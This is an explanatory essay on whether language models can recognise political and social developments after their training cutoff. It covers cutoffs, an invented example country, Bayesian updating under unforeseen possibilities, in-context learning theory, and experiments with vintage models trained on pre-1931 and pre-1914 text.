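# Whether AI Systems Can Recognise Genuinely New Social and Political Developments

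## What a trained model fixes, and what counts as new

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly everything it can state about the world without outside help comes from text its developer gathered before a certain date, but people also ask it about elections, laws, movements and institutions that came later. Whether it can recognise these as new depends on what "recognise" and "new" mean, and each word has several meanings.

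### How a model gets its picture of the world

A language model is first trained to guess the next word in a text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. The model receives "Mary" and guesses the next word. A program compares the guess with the actual word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that "had" becomes a little more likely. Then the model receives "Mary had", and so on through a very large amount of text.

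Those numbers are the model's weights (many papers call them parameters). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that the model keeps no copies of the text it has processed, only weights that each example has shifted slightly, although a model can still reproduce some much-repeated passages word for word. A model gives the right name for a prime minister because many sentences shifted its weights towards that name, so there is no "prime minister" entry that an editor could correct when the news changes.

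Developers call this stage pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then teach it to behave like one through post-training, in which they train it further on chosen examples, reward some kinds of output and penalise others. Anthropic (2026) describes the training of its Claude Opus 5.5 in these two steps. Post-training affects how a model behaves more than what it knows, and this includes whether it hedges, defers to the person asking or admits ignorance.

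The *International AI Safety Report* also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A system can therefore use web access to report this morning's news, even though the model itself contains none of it.

### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing or almost nothing. A post-cutoff event is one that happened after that date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the latest date represented in the training data as the effective cutoff and assumes the model encodes facts as they stood on that date.

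A model's knowledge has a blurrier edge than a single cutoff date suggests. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of the training data and an often earlier one up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has training data through July 2025 but reliable knowledge only through January 2025. In Anthropic's *Models overview*, the two dates coincide for one model and are five months apart for the next. The gap probably arises because people go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered when the developer collects the text. Coverage also varies by subject. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. A small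 regional movement founded before the cutoff may therefore be missing from the weights, just as one founded afterwards would be.

Every model is already out of date when it reaches the public. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it launched on 3 September, four months later. The gap widens for as long as people use the model, because the weights normally stay fixed after release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not change the weights behind an existing model name and gives each updated version a new name. The software around the model can still change, which sometimes shifts the model's behaviour slightly.

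### Three routes for later information

Later information can still reach a model through its context, retrieval or new training. Without these, a model with weights W draws its answer from the probability distribution P(answer | question; W).

The context is all the text a model can see while it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and search results. A user who types "there was an election last week, and here is the result" changes the distribution to P(answer | news, question; W). Researchers call it in-context learning when a model uses information or examples in the context without any change to its weights, W. It works immediately and takes little compute. GPT-6 Astra accepts a context of about a million tokens, the word-pieces that models process, which is enough for several long novels. But as *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) points out, whatever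 a model picks up this way is gone when the session ends.

Retrieval means fetching documents, often by web search, and placing them in the context. The model processes them as it would pasted text, and W again does not change. With retrieval, the user need not have heard the news, but something has to decide whether to search, choose the search terms and pick among the results. Some products also save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) counts external memory, such as these notes, as a place where an update can be stored, alongside the context and the weights.

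New training replaces W with W′, so the model answers from P(answer | question; W′) without a reminder in its context. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any training that changes the weights of an already trained model. One version, which *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) examines, resumes the original next-token prediction using only text from after the cutoff. Another freezes most of the weights and trains a small added set. Individual conversations do not trigger such training. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers as updating deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months. Outsiders may not be able to fine-tune a model themselves. OpenAI, for example, does not offer fine-tuning of GPT-6 Astra, so its customers can only supply new information through the context and retrieval.

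Training a model's weights on new material risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill. Continual learning is the wider aim of learning from new material over time while keeping what was learned before.

### Four kinds of newness

Whether something is new to a system depends on what the system has experienced and on its task. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) defines novelty informally as something "unknown to another thing at a moment in time". *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal definition. Let E be the set of world states a system has experienced, and let D(w, w′) measure how different two states are for a given task. A state w′ is new if D(w, w′) exceeds a chosen threshold δ for every w in E. Because both D and δ depend on the task, a cabinet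 reshuffle is new to a system that answers questions about ministers but may not be new to one that translates recipes.

That definition does not specify what kind of thing has changed, which matters a good deal for social and political developments. In an invented example, a model has been trained on plenty of text about a country called Velland, up to the end of 2024.

**A changed value.** In 2025 Velland's prime minister, Tomas Orr, resigns, and Ines Marr takes over. Researchers often write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so (Velland, prime minister, Orr) becomes (Velland, prime minister, Marr). The model already has the country, the office and the general pattern that prime ministers come and go, and lacks only the new prime minister's name.

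**An event thought very unlikely.** Velland's king goes on television and abolishes the monarchy. Every concept in that sentence is familiar, and the model could have written it as fiction, but it would have given the sentence a very low probability as news. The usual measure of this improbability is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. In base 2, a text with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in a million has about 20.

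**A new concept or movement with a new name.** In 2026 thousands of Vellanders begin calling themselves Quorates. Before each election they hold a lottery, and all vote as the winner chooses. They have no candidates and no programme. The model can spell "Quorate", but the word has no associations in the weights, and the nearest old categories (party, pressure group, vote-buying ring) are all misleading. An update has to add triples about a subject that did not exist before. Sometimes the name is an old word with a new sense, which is harder to spot. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) lists new words, newly named entities and shifts in concepts as separate things for a test to cover.

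**A regularity that has stopped holding.** For fifty years, whichever side carried Velland's mining towns won the country. That stopped being true after 2024. Every sentence in the training text about past elections is still true, but those sentences no longer support the inference that whoever carries the mining towns will win the next election. Nothing has a new name, and the change did not happen on a single day. Boult and colleagues allow that a shift in how often things occur can count as novelty even if no new objects appear.

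The kinds overlap. The end of the monarchy also changes the value of "head of state", and the Quorates' lotteries might be exactly why the mining towns stopped matching the national result. Separating the kinds is still useful because they need different repairs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* makes a related distinction between two kinds of change over time. A model should rewrite only the affected belief when a discrete fact changes, but when a trend drifts slowly, it should keep whatever structure persists from year to year and disregard the noise. A broken regularity is hard to handle under this scheme because the first election that violates the rule looks just like noise.

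### Five things that "recognise" can mean

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose systems had to detect, characterise and accommodate novelty in their surroundings. These three steps need to be divided further for language models, because people can tell a model the news in words, and the model ordinarily loses it when the conversation ends. Here, "accept" and "know" describe a system's output and do not imply an inner life.

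Suppose a Vellander pastes in a neighbour's letter that mentions the Quorates and asks for help with the grammar. A system that *notices unprompted* would signal, without being asked, that its training does not cover the Quorates. High surprisal alone does not count as noticing, because typing errors and good poems also have high surprisal, and the value has no effect unless something in the output depends on it.

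Boult and colleagues name three ways this can go wrong. A novelty is imperceptible if the change never shows up in what the system observes, as when nobody mentions the Quorates and no search finds them. It is ignored if evidence of the change does show up but the system carries on as before. It is faux if the system registers a change that has not happened, as with a hoax.

*Accepting when told* means that the system learns from a user or a search result that Marr is now prime minister, and proceeds on that basis. Chatbots that told users real news was false failed to do this. Because hoaxes exist, a system should accept claims in proportion to the quality of the source, so one that agrees with every claim does not have this ability either.

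Zheng and colleagues sort test questions in a way that fits the ability to work out consequences well. A single-hop question asks for the new fact itself, such as who is prime minister of Velland. A multi-hop question requires a chain of facts, such as which university Velland's prime minister attended. A causal question asks about effects that no source has stated, such as what Marr's move means for the ministry she left.

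*Dynamics of Beliefs* credits Katsuno and Mendelzon with distinguishing belief revision, which improves beliefs in light of better evidence, from belief update, which responds to a change in the world. If Marr takes office in 2025, an update should keep the belief "Orr was prime minister in 2024", because it is still true. If it turns out that Orr never held the office, a revision should remove it. Deciding which beliefs a change has made obsolete and which still hold is a form of the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence.

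*Retaining* a new fact means that it is still available in a later conversation without anyone repeating it. A system can do this by saving a note, which leaves the model inside it unchanged. The model itself can retain the fact only through new training.

*Knowing that one may be out of date.* Asked who governs Velland, a system might answer that Orr did at the end of 2024 and that this may have changed. It can do this without recent news if it has some grasp of its training cutoff and of how often governments change. Knowing the current date helps, but the date has to come from the context because the weights don't contain it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* distinguishes two errors that look alike from outside. Answering "Orr" after Orr has left office is stale recall, an answer that was correct at the time of training. Naming somebody who never held the office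 is confabulation. Abstention, declining to answer or saying that one does not know, avoids both errors but also withholds answers that are still correct.

A system can have any of these abilities without the others. A program that counts words in newspapers may pick out "Quorate" within hours but be unable to answer any question about it. A chatbot may accept Marr's appointment and reason about it without error for an hour, but have lost it by the next conversation. After fine-tuning, another may recite that Marr is prime minister but still name Orr when asked who will represent Velland at a summit. A chatbot that adds "my information may be out of date" to every reply, even one about the boiling point of water, shows little of the fifth ability despite using the right words.

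So a test's method determines which abilities it can reveal. Probability theory is a somewhat different kind of evidence, because it concerns what a learner of a given design could possibly do and doesn't test any system. The table below roughly divides the other kinds of evidence. The vintage models in its second row are language models trained only on text written before a chosen historical date.

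| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it mostly leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or texts from after the cutoff, with no news supplied | Knowing that one may be out of date; how unexpected later text is | Accepting, retaining |
| Vintage models | How unexpected decades of known later history are; accepting it when told | Whether today's much larger models behave alike |
| News placed in the prompt | Accepting, working out consequences | Noticing, retaining |
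| Web search | Whether the system looks, and uses what it finds | Retaining |
| Programs that watch news streams | Noticing | Working out consequences |
| Observation of deployed chatbots | Accepting, and admitting that one may be out of date, in real use | Causes, since outsiders seldom see the full context |
| Experiments that change the weights | Retaining, working out consequences | Noticing |

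Noticing is the hardest of the five to test in a language model, because an experimenter who writes a question about the Quorates, or picks the articles for a training run, has already done the noticing for the model.

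## What probability theory says about learning the unforeseen

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a belief should change when evidence arrives. It works for any possibility the learner has allowed for, however unlikely, but gives no guidance about possibilities the learner never considered. One influential theory suggests that language models have the same limit.

### A shocking report and a wrong date

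A hypothesis H might be "the army has seized power in Velland". Its prior is its probability before some evidence E arrives, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. So the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

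Suppose a user pastes a report of the coup into a chat, and such a report is ten times as likely to appear if the coup is real as if someone has made it up. Suppose also that Velland was so tense when the training data ended that the chance of a coup was about 2% in any month. A model that works as though no time has passed since its cutoff has a prior of about 0.02. If it allows for eighteen months of unseen history, its prior should be 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 0.30.

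| What the model assumes about the date | Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the report | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time has passed | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Eighteen months have passed | 0.30 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The model in the top row reasons correctly from a wrong date when it concludes that the report is probably false. Making it readier to believe reports would be a poor fix, because moving from 0.02 to 0.81 would require it to treat the report as about 210 times more likely if it were true than if it were false, and it would then believe many hoaxes. Supplying the right date solves the problem without changing how the model weighs evidence. Deployed chatbots have sometimes taken real news for fiction, and a wrong date is one possible cause.

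In the middle row, the coup report is about three times as likely if eighteen months have passed as if none have, so it should also raise the probability of the later date from 50% to about 76%. A model that updated this way would treat surprising news partly as evidence that its own information is old.

More evidence can also make up for a bad prior. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would raise the probability to 0.95 even for the model in the top row. But ten newspapers reprinting the same agency story provide little more evidence than one report.

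### Possibilities with no probability at all

If a hypothesis has a prior probability of exactly zero, multiplying its prior odds by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so even three thousand independent reports would not raise its probability. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to use priors of zero and one only for logical falsehoods and logical truths. But nobody can assign a probability to a specific idea they have never had.

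Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who thinks a restaurant's kitchen is equally likely to be clean or careless. In a clean kitchen 1% of dishes carry salmonella, and in a careless one 20% do. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. That result has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about 0.00032 if it is careless, so Bayes' rule makes the careless kitchen more than three million times likelier. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she had given this possibility a prior probability of even one in a thousand, its probability after the tests would have been about 0.86. But she had not thought of it beforehand and so had given it no prior, which meant that Bayes' rule could not assign it a probability after the tests.

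The inspector was almost certain of a conclusion that was wrong, or at least premature, and her posterior gave no indication of the problem. The warning sign was that her evidence was very improbable under both hypotheses, with a surprisal of between 12 and 13 bits. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that such surprise typically prompts people to introduce a new theory, but their model does not cover that decision.

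In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines it as the hypothesis that all available theories are false. When someone thinks of a new theory, its prior probability comes out of the reserve. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off", and complained that it gives later theories smaller and smaller shares and doesn't adequately describe scientific revolutions.

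A catch-all also makes no predictions. Nobody can say how likely five positive tests are if the truth is something nobody has thought of, so Bayes' rule has no likelihood to work with. Shimony declined to give the catch-all a number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn write its prior as an unknown. The inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is three million times likelier than a clean one, because the unknowns cancel. She can no longer say how probable either is outright, and she seems to have no basis for doing so.

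*The “catch-all” factor* (2015) says that a "something else" hypothesis is workable as long as one can honestly call it improbable. A model eighteen months past its cutoff is far from meeting this condition, because something it has no record of has almost certainly happened.

### What happens to old beliefs when a new possibility appears

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø ask what should happen to old probabilities when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. They build the set of possibilities from actions and their consequences. With two actions and two consequences, there are four ways things can turn out, since either action might lead to either consequence. A third consequence raises the number to nine. Columbus, for example, could plan for sinking or for reaching India, but discovering a new continent was not among the outcomes he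 considered.

Some of their examples involve no new consequence. The invention of option trading added new actions that led to familiar gains and losses. In Panama, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but not the link between them.

Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out and scales up the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø's rule runs the other way, hence "reverse Bayesianism". A new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. If A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other, and P⁺ is the probability after the discovery:

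P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose a forecaster gives Velland's Left a 50% chance of winning an election, the Right 30% and the Centre 20%. She then hears of a new Harbour Party and gives it 10%. Under the rule, the old parties' chances fall to 45%, 27% and 18%. The rule gives no way to judge whether 10% was sensible for the Harbour Party.

The rule also fails if the Harbour Party draws its votes mainly from the Left, because the Left's odds against the Right should then fall. Steele and Stefánsson object to the rule on these grounds in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning his surprise party, a possibility he had never considered. He now rightly thinks an affair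 is less likely relative to ordinary friendship.

The rule can fail even when a discovery only splits up the old possibilities. In another of their examples, a filmgoer expects either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that the language could be easy or hard. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers. So she now considers a thriller likelier relative to a comedy than she did before, although her old list already covered every film she is considering.

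A defender of the rule can split these cases into two steps, first adding the new possibility while keeping the existing odds the same, and then changing those odds through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens at the second step to justify a change, so the only reason for the split is to save the rule. They accept that the rule holds when the discovery has no bearing on how likely A is compared with B, but they think there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it doesn't.

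Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosened the original proposal by letting a discovery rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Roussos (2024, *Awareness revision and belief extension*) argues that a theory of how the set of possibilities changes has to come before any rule for extending beliefs to it. For social and political developments, Steele and Stefánsson's objection looks decisive against a general rule. New parties and movements seldom affect the existing ones evenly, so a system that learned of one but kept all its old odds among the existing ones would miss much of what mattered.

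### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The points above apply to language models if those models learn in a similar way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that in-context learning works much like the updating described above. On this account, every document in the training data has a hidden "concept" behind it, such as the pattern of short biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept.

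A prompt can exploit this ability. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers the biography concept and continues with "Polish". In symbols, with a sum over all concepts (an integral if they form a continuum):

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each example in the prompt multiplies the odds between two concepts by a likelihood ratio, as the coup report did. After n examples, a wrong concept has a weight of roughly exp(n·r) relative to the right one. If the examples favour the right concept strongly enough, r is negative and this weight shrinks towards zero as n grows.

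The proof assumes that the right concept belongs to the family behind the training data. Xie and colleagues also tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five other concepts.

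Recent theoretical results have the same restriction. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They prove that uncertainty about which family of tasks a prompt belongs to falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided the task comes from the same mixture as in training. If the inputs differ from those in training, the error bound grows in proportion to the size of the shift. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, state that a task with zero probability in pretraining keeps zero posterior probability for every prompt, however many examples it contains.

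If real models work like this, it seems they could not learn what a new movement is from any description in the context. Training could not have covered a movement founded after the cutoff, so the movement would have a prior of zero. The argument assumes that models really do Bayesian inference over what their training contained, and that a new development falls outside it.

### Evidence on the Bayesian account

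The clearest experiments use small models trained on numerical data, because researchers then know exactly what the training covered. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) describes a model with 9.5 million weights trained on sequences of inputs and outputs, some from straight lines and some from waves. Given a few points from a new line or wave, the model identified the family and predicted well. When the points came from the sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one of the two dominated and erratic if both contributed substantially. It also predicted poorly on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range.

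That fits the worrying conclusion, but Raventós, Paul and colleagues found an exception to it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers that determined how inputs turned into outputs. The team trained models on M different lists and tested them on new ones. If a strict Bayesian's prior covers only the M training lists, its best estimate of a new list is a weighted average of them.

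With up to about 64 lists, the models behaved like that Bayesian and did badly on new tasks. As M grew, they departed from it. There was a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, beyond which extra training data pushed the models towards ridge regression, a standard method that can fit any list. Diverse training had made them more general than their training data strictly justified, so they solved new tasks almost optimally but made slightly worse predictions on the tasks they had trained on.

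The two results are compatible because Raventós and colleagues' new tasks had a familiar form with unfamiliar numbers, while Yadlowsky and colleagues' blends had an unfamiliar form. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), also reports transformers that generalise to kinds of function absent from their training, so even the difficulty with unfamiliar forms may depend on the setup. Yadlowsky and colleagues say it is unclear how to define a family of tasks, or a blend of two, in natural language.

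Evidence from full-sized language models is thinner. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models eight worked examples before a reasoning problem. Examples of the same depth as the problem helped slightly more than shallow ones, which brought no significant gain. The paper interprets this as consistent with the Bayesian account, but the support is weak because easier examples might help less for many reasons. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites contrary evidence from a study that found language models violating the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that when the order of examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner should not expect its forecasts to drift in a predictable direction. Language models' forecasts did drift, so the models are at best approximate Bayesians.

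Even a model that behaves like a Bayesian need not keep the prior it learned in training. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a model to infer which prior to use from sample datasets placed at the front of its context. The model matched ideal Bayesian predictors and performed well on priors outside its training range. A general chatbot without this training may not do as well, but stating today's date in its prompt similarly supplies information that should change its prior.

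### Every string has some probability

The second premise, that a new development falls outside what the training covered, has an obvious weakness, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite text also has a probability above zero, including one about Quorates. The model can therefore compute P(answer | news) however improbable the news was.

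This reply is correct but incomplete, because the probability a model gives a sentence can differ from the probability it gives the state of affairs the sentence describes. A model might give "the Quorates held their lottery" some probability only as fiction, and then predict that a story follows. A small prior also takes a lot of evidence to overcome. Starting from one in a million, it takes six independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, to reach even odds.

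The reply is stronger when combined with the point that new concepts have old parts. Lotteries, elections and agreements to vote together all appear in the training text, and a paragraph can combine them into a Quorate. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might similarly handle certain unseen concepts by combining familiar meanings with familiar operations, such as copying and reordering, in pairings that were absent from its training.

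Tong and colleagues apply this to tasks. A task with zero probability as a whole may break down into steps that each have positive probability, which a model can carry out one at a time. Errors add up across the steps, so a single unfamiliar step can make the result wrong. The researchers tested this on a small Llama model, with seven-digit addition as the target task. Results were steadier when the plan consisted of operations the model had practised. When the plan included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, the model did worse than when it was asked for the answer directly. The researchers supplied the plan in both cases, and their theory does not cover how a model would find one.

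They also gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, up to 50 examples of addition written with a multiplication sign. The model's probabilities for the correct digits fluctuated at first and settled as the examples accumulated. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probabilities stayed erratic even after many examples. This suggests that a model can adapt to a strange label if people use it consistently, which is encouraging for old words with new senses. But in the first months of a real movement, its members, its opponents and the newspapers may all use its name differently.

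Much of the disagreement depends on how broad a "concept" is allowed to be. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats in-context learning as inference over latent concepts, yet counts learning a novel language from the context as an example of it. If one of the concepts is "whatever language this material describes", the Bayesian account still holds, but it no longer implies that a model cannot learn something new.

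### How far the reply reaches

Probability theory fully handles a changed value, such as a new prime minister. The AI system lacks only Ines Marr's name, which is much like Raventós and colleagues' new numbers in a familiar form. The rest is ordinary weighing of evidence, in which the date matters a good deal because a change of prime minister becomes more likely with every month.

Probability theory can also handle an event thought very unlikely, such as the end of Velland's monarchy, because its prior is above zero. But a model may set that prior far too low, either because it is wrong about the current date or because its training text treated the monarchy as permanent. Several good independent sources can outweigh a prior that is too low.

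The reply only partly covers the case of a new movement. A model can assemble the concept of a Quorate from lotteries and bloc voting if it is given a good description, but somebody has to write that description first. A model given only passing mentions of Quorates may place them in the nearest old category, much as Yadlowsky and colleagues' model did well only when a blend was mostly one familiar thing. Even once it has the concept, the model has to work out which of its other beliefs about Vellandish politics should change, and Steele and Stefánsson's examples suggest that there is no general formula for doing so.

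A broken regularity is the hardest case because the evidence comes slowly. Its probability doesn't start at zero, since any model could write the sentence "The mining towns no longer predict the winner." Suppose the mining towns match the national result in 95% of elections while the old rule holds and in 50% once it has gone. A mismatch is then ten times as likely if the rule has gone, the same likelihood ratio as for the coup report. If the prior probability that the rule has gone is 0.02, one mismatch raises it to 0.17 and a second raises it to 0.67. If the second election follows the old pattern instead, the probability falls to about 0.10. An ideal reasoner could be unsure for years. An explanation of what changed, such as Quorates moving into the mining towns, could shift the odds much faster, but only if somebody has worked it out.

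### What theory can settle about real systems

Any system that weighs evidence can reason well and still disbelieve true news, so a test that counts disbelief as a failure should record what date the system was working from. Such a system also can't add a new hypothesis by updating within a fixed set. To handle genuinely new concepts, it needs either a broad enough set from the start or a way to build more hypotheses.

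Theory cannot establish which of these a given language model has, because nobody can list the concepts a model has learned from a trillion words of text. Tong and colleagues do not claim that their odd symbols had zero probability in pretraining, because they cannot observe this for a real model. Their theorems also describe an ideal predictor, which an actual model matches only up to an error that has to be measured separately. Post-training also changes how a model responds to surprising claims. The argument that a model can never learn in context what its training did not cover is therefore valid for a strict Bayesian with a narrow set of concepts, but experiments have already shown small models with diverse training learning such things in context. When a chatbot rejects a true report, the cause could be a wrong date, too little trust in the source or a missing concept. Its answer may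 look the same in each case, so separating the causes takes experiments that vary one at a time.

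## How models fare with events, words and opinions from after their training

To test how a model handles something new, researchers have to know what its training left out. This is difficult with commercial models because developers seldom publish their training data, and the data runs so close to the present that there is little later material to test the model on. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling such a model to behave as though the year were 1930 does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Some researchers therefore train "vintage" models from scratch on old text and test them on developments from the decades that followed.

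### Two models of the past

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the 1931 cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of those tokens come from books in Harvard's library.

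Both models are weak by current standards, partly because they are small and partly because all their text had to come from scanned paper, which scanning software transcribes with many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary scans achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Scanning errors may therefore be part of the reason when a vintage model fails at something modern.

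Keeping later text out is also difficult. A 1925 book may carry a preface from 1960, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. A version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three of his New Deal laws, although its training text was meant to end before he first won the presidency in 1932. The released model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to series that began before 1914 and continued afterwards. Their filter used the year a series started, so it let in text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a journal of the US House of Representatives that began in 1789.

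To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 historical events and required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The chat version of talkie managed this for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and almost none after it. The best version of TypewriterLM scored 6.2% before its cutoff and 0.1% after. The low scores on later events suggest little leakage, but the evidence is weaker for TypewriterLM. It could recall only about one in sixteen of the events it was supposed to learn, so it could have absorbed a good deal of later material without being able to recall it.

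Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can expose it to modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers at this stage, and an earlier version of talkie ended up answering in numbered lists like those in web articles. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by building each example answer almost entirely from words in the historical passage it was based on.

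### How surprising later history is

Both teams then measured how improbable their models found descriptions of later events. Raw surprisal would be misleading, because a long description is less probable than a short one whatever it is about. Counting per token doesn't help much either, since different models cut text into different tokens. The teams therefore used bits per byte:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

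The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the surprisal of the whole description, measured with natural logarithms, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. Each character of plain English text takes one byte, so an 80-character description with a surprisal of 96 bits scores 1.2 bits per byte.

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the New York Times feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rose after talkie's cutoff, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Luo and colleagues built a similar test, HISTORY-EVENT, from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. Average surprisal for the base version of TypewriterLM was 1.24 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.60 after it. For talkie, the averages were 1.14 and 1.61. Llama 3.1, a modern model whose training covers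 almost the whole period, showed no such rise.

For an 80-character description, TypewriterLM's increase is about 30 bits, which makes the later description several hundred million times less probable. Part of the increase comes from the wording rather than the events themselves, because later events are described with later vocabulary and the scored text in HISTORY-EVENT included the year. A year such as 1969 seldom appears in books from before 1914.

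*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows that a rising curve can also appear without a matching cutoff. Liu trained a model with 983 million weights on 12,262 Classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then tested it on court annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals recount events from 1645 to 1911 year by year. Because some passages are harder for any model, Liu divided the model's surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four modern models, the corresponding figure was between 0.99 and 1.01.

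So far this agrees with the English results. But the figure also rose by 9 to 20% for other models of older Chinese text, even though their training did not stop at 1840. It rose by 9% even for one trained on a collection that contained the annals.

Liu then trained smaller models that differed only in their training text. One was trained on the books selected for the 1840 cutoff, and another on the same books plus 2.7% more text from later court records and other late works. The added text cut the rise in surprisal from 33% to 16%, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start. A third model, trained on nothing labelled as from the Qing dynasty (which began in 1644), had 17% higher surprisal on events after 1840 than the model trained on books up to 1840. Neither model's training text covered those years, so the difference came from familiarity with Qing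 official prose.

Surprisal therefore reflects how well the training text covers the sources and style of the test text. This coverage often changes around the cutoff, but the shape of a surprisal curve can't establish where the cutoff is. The curve can also miss contamination. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The problem emerged when the faulty model was given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840 and continued it with the next, which began in 1851.

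### Surprise without recognition

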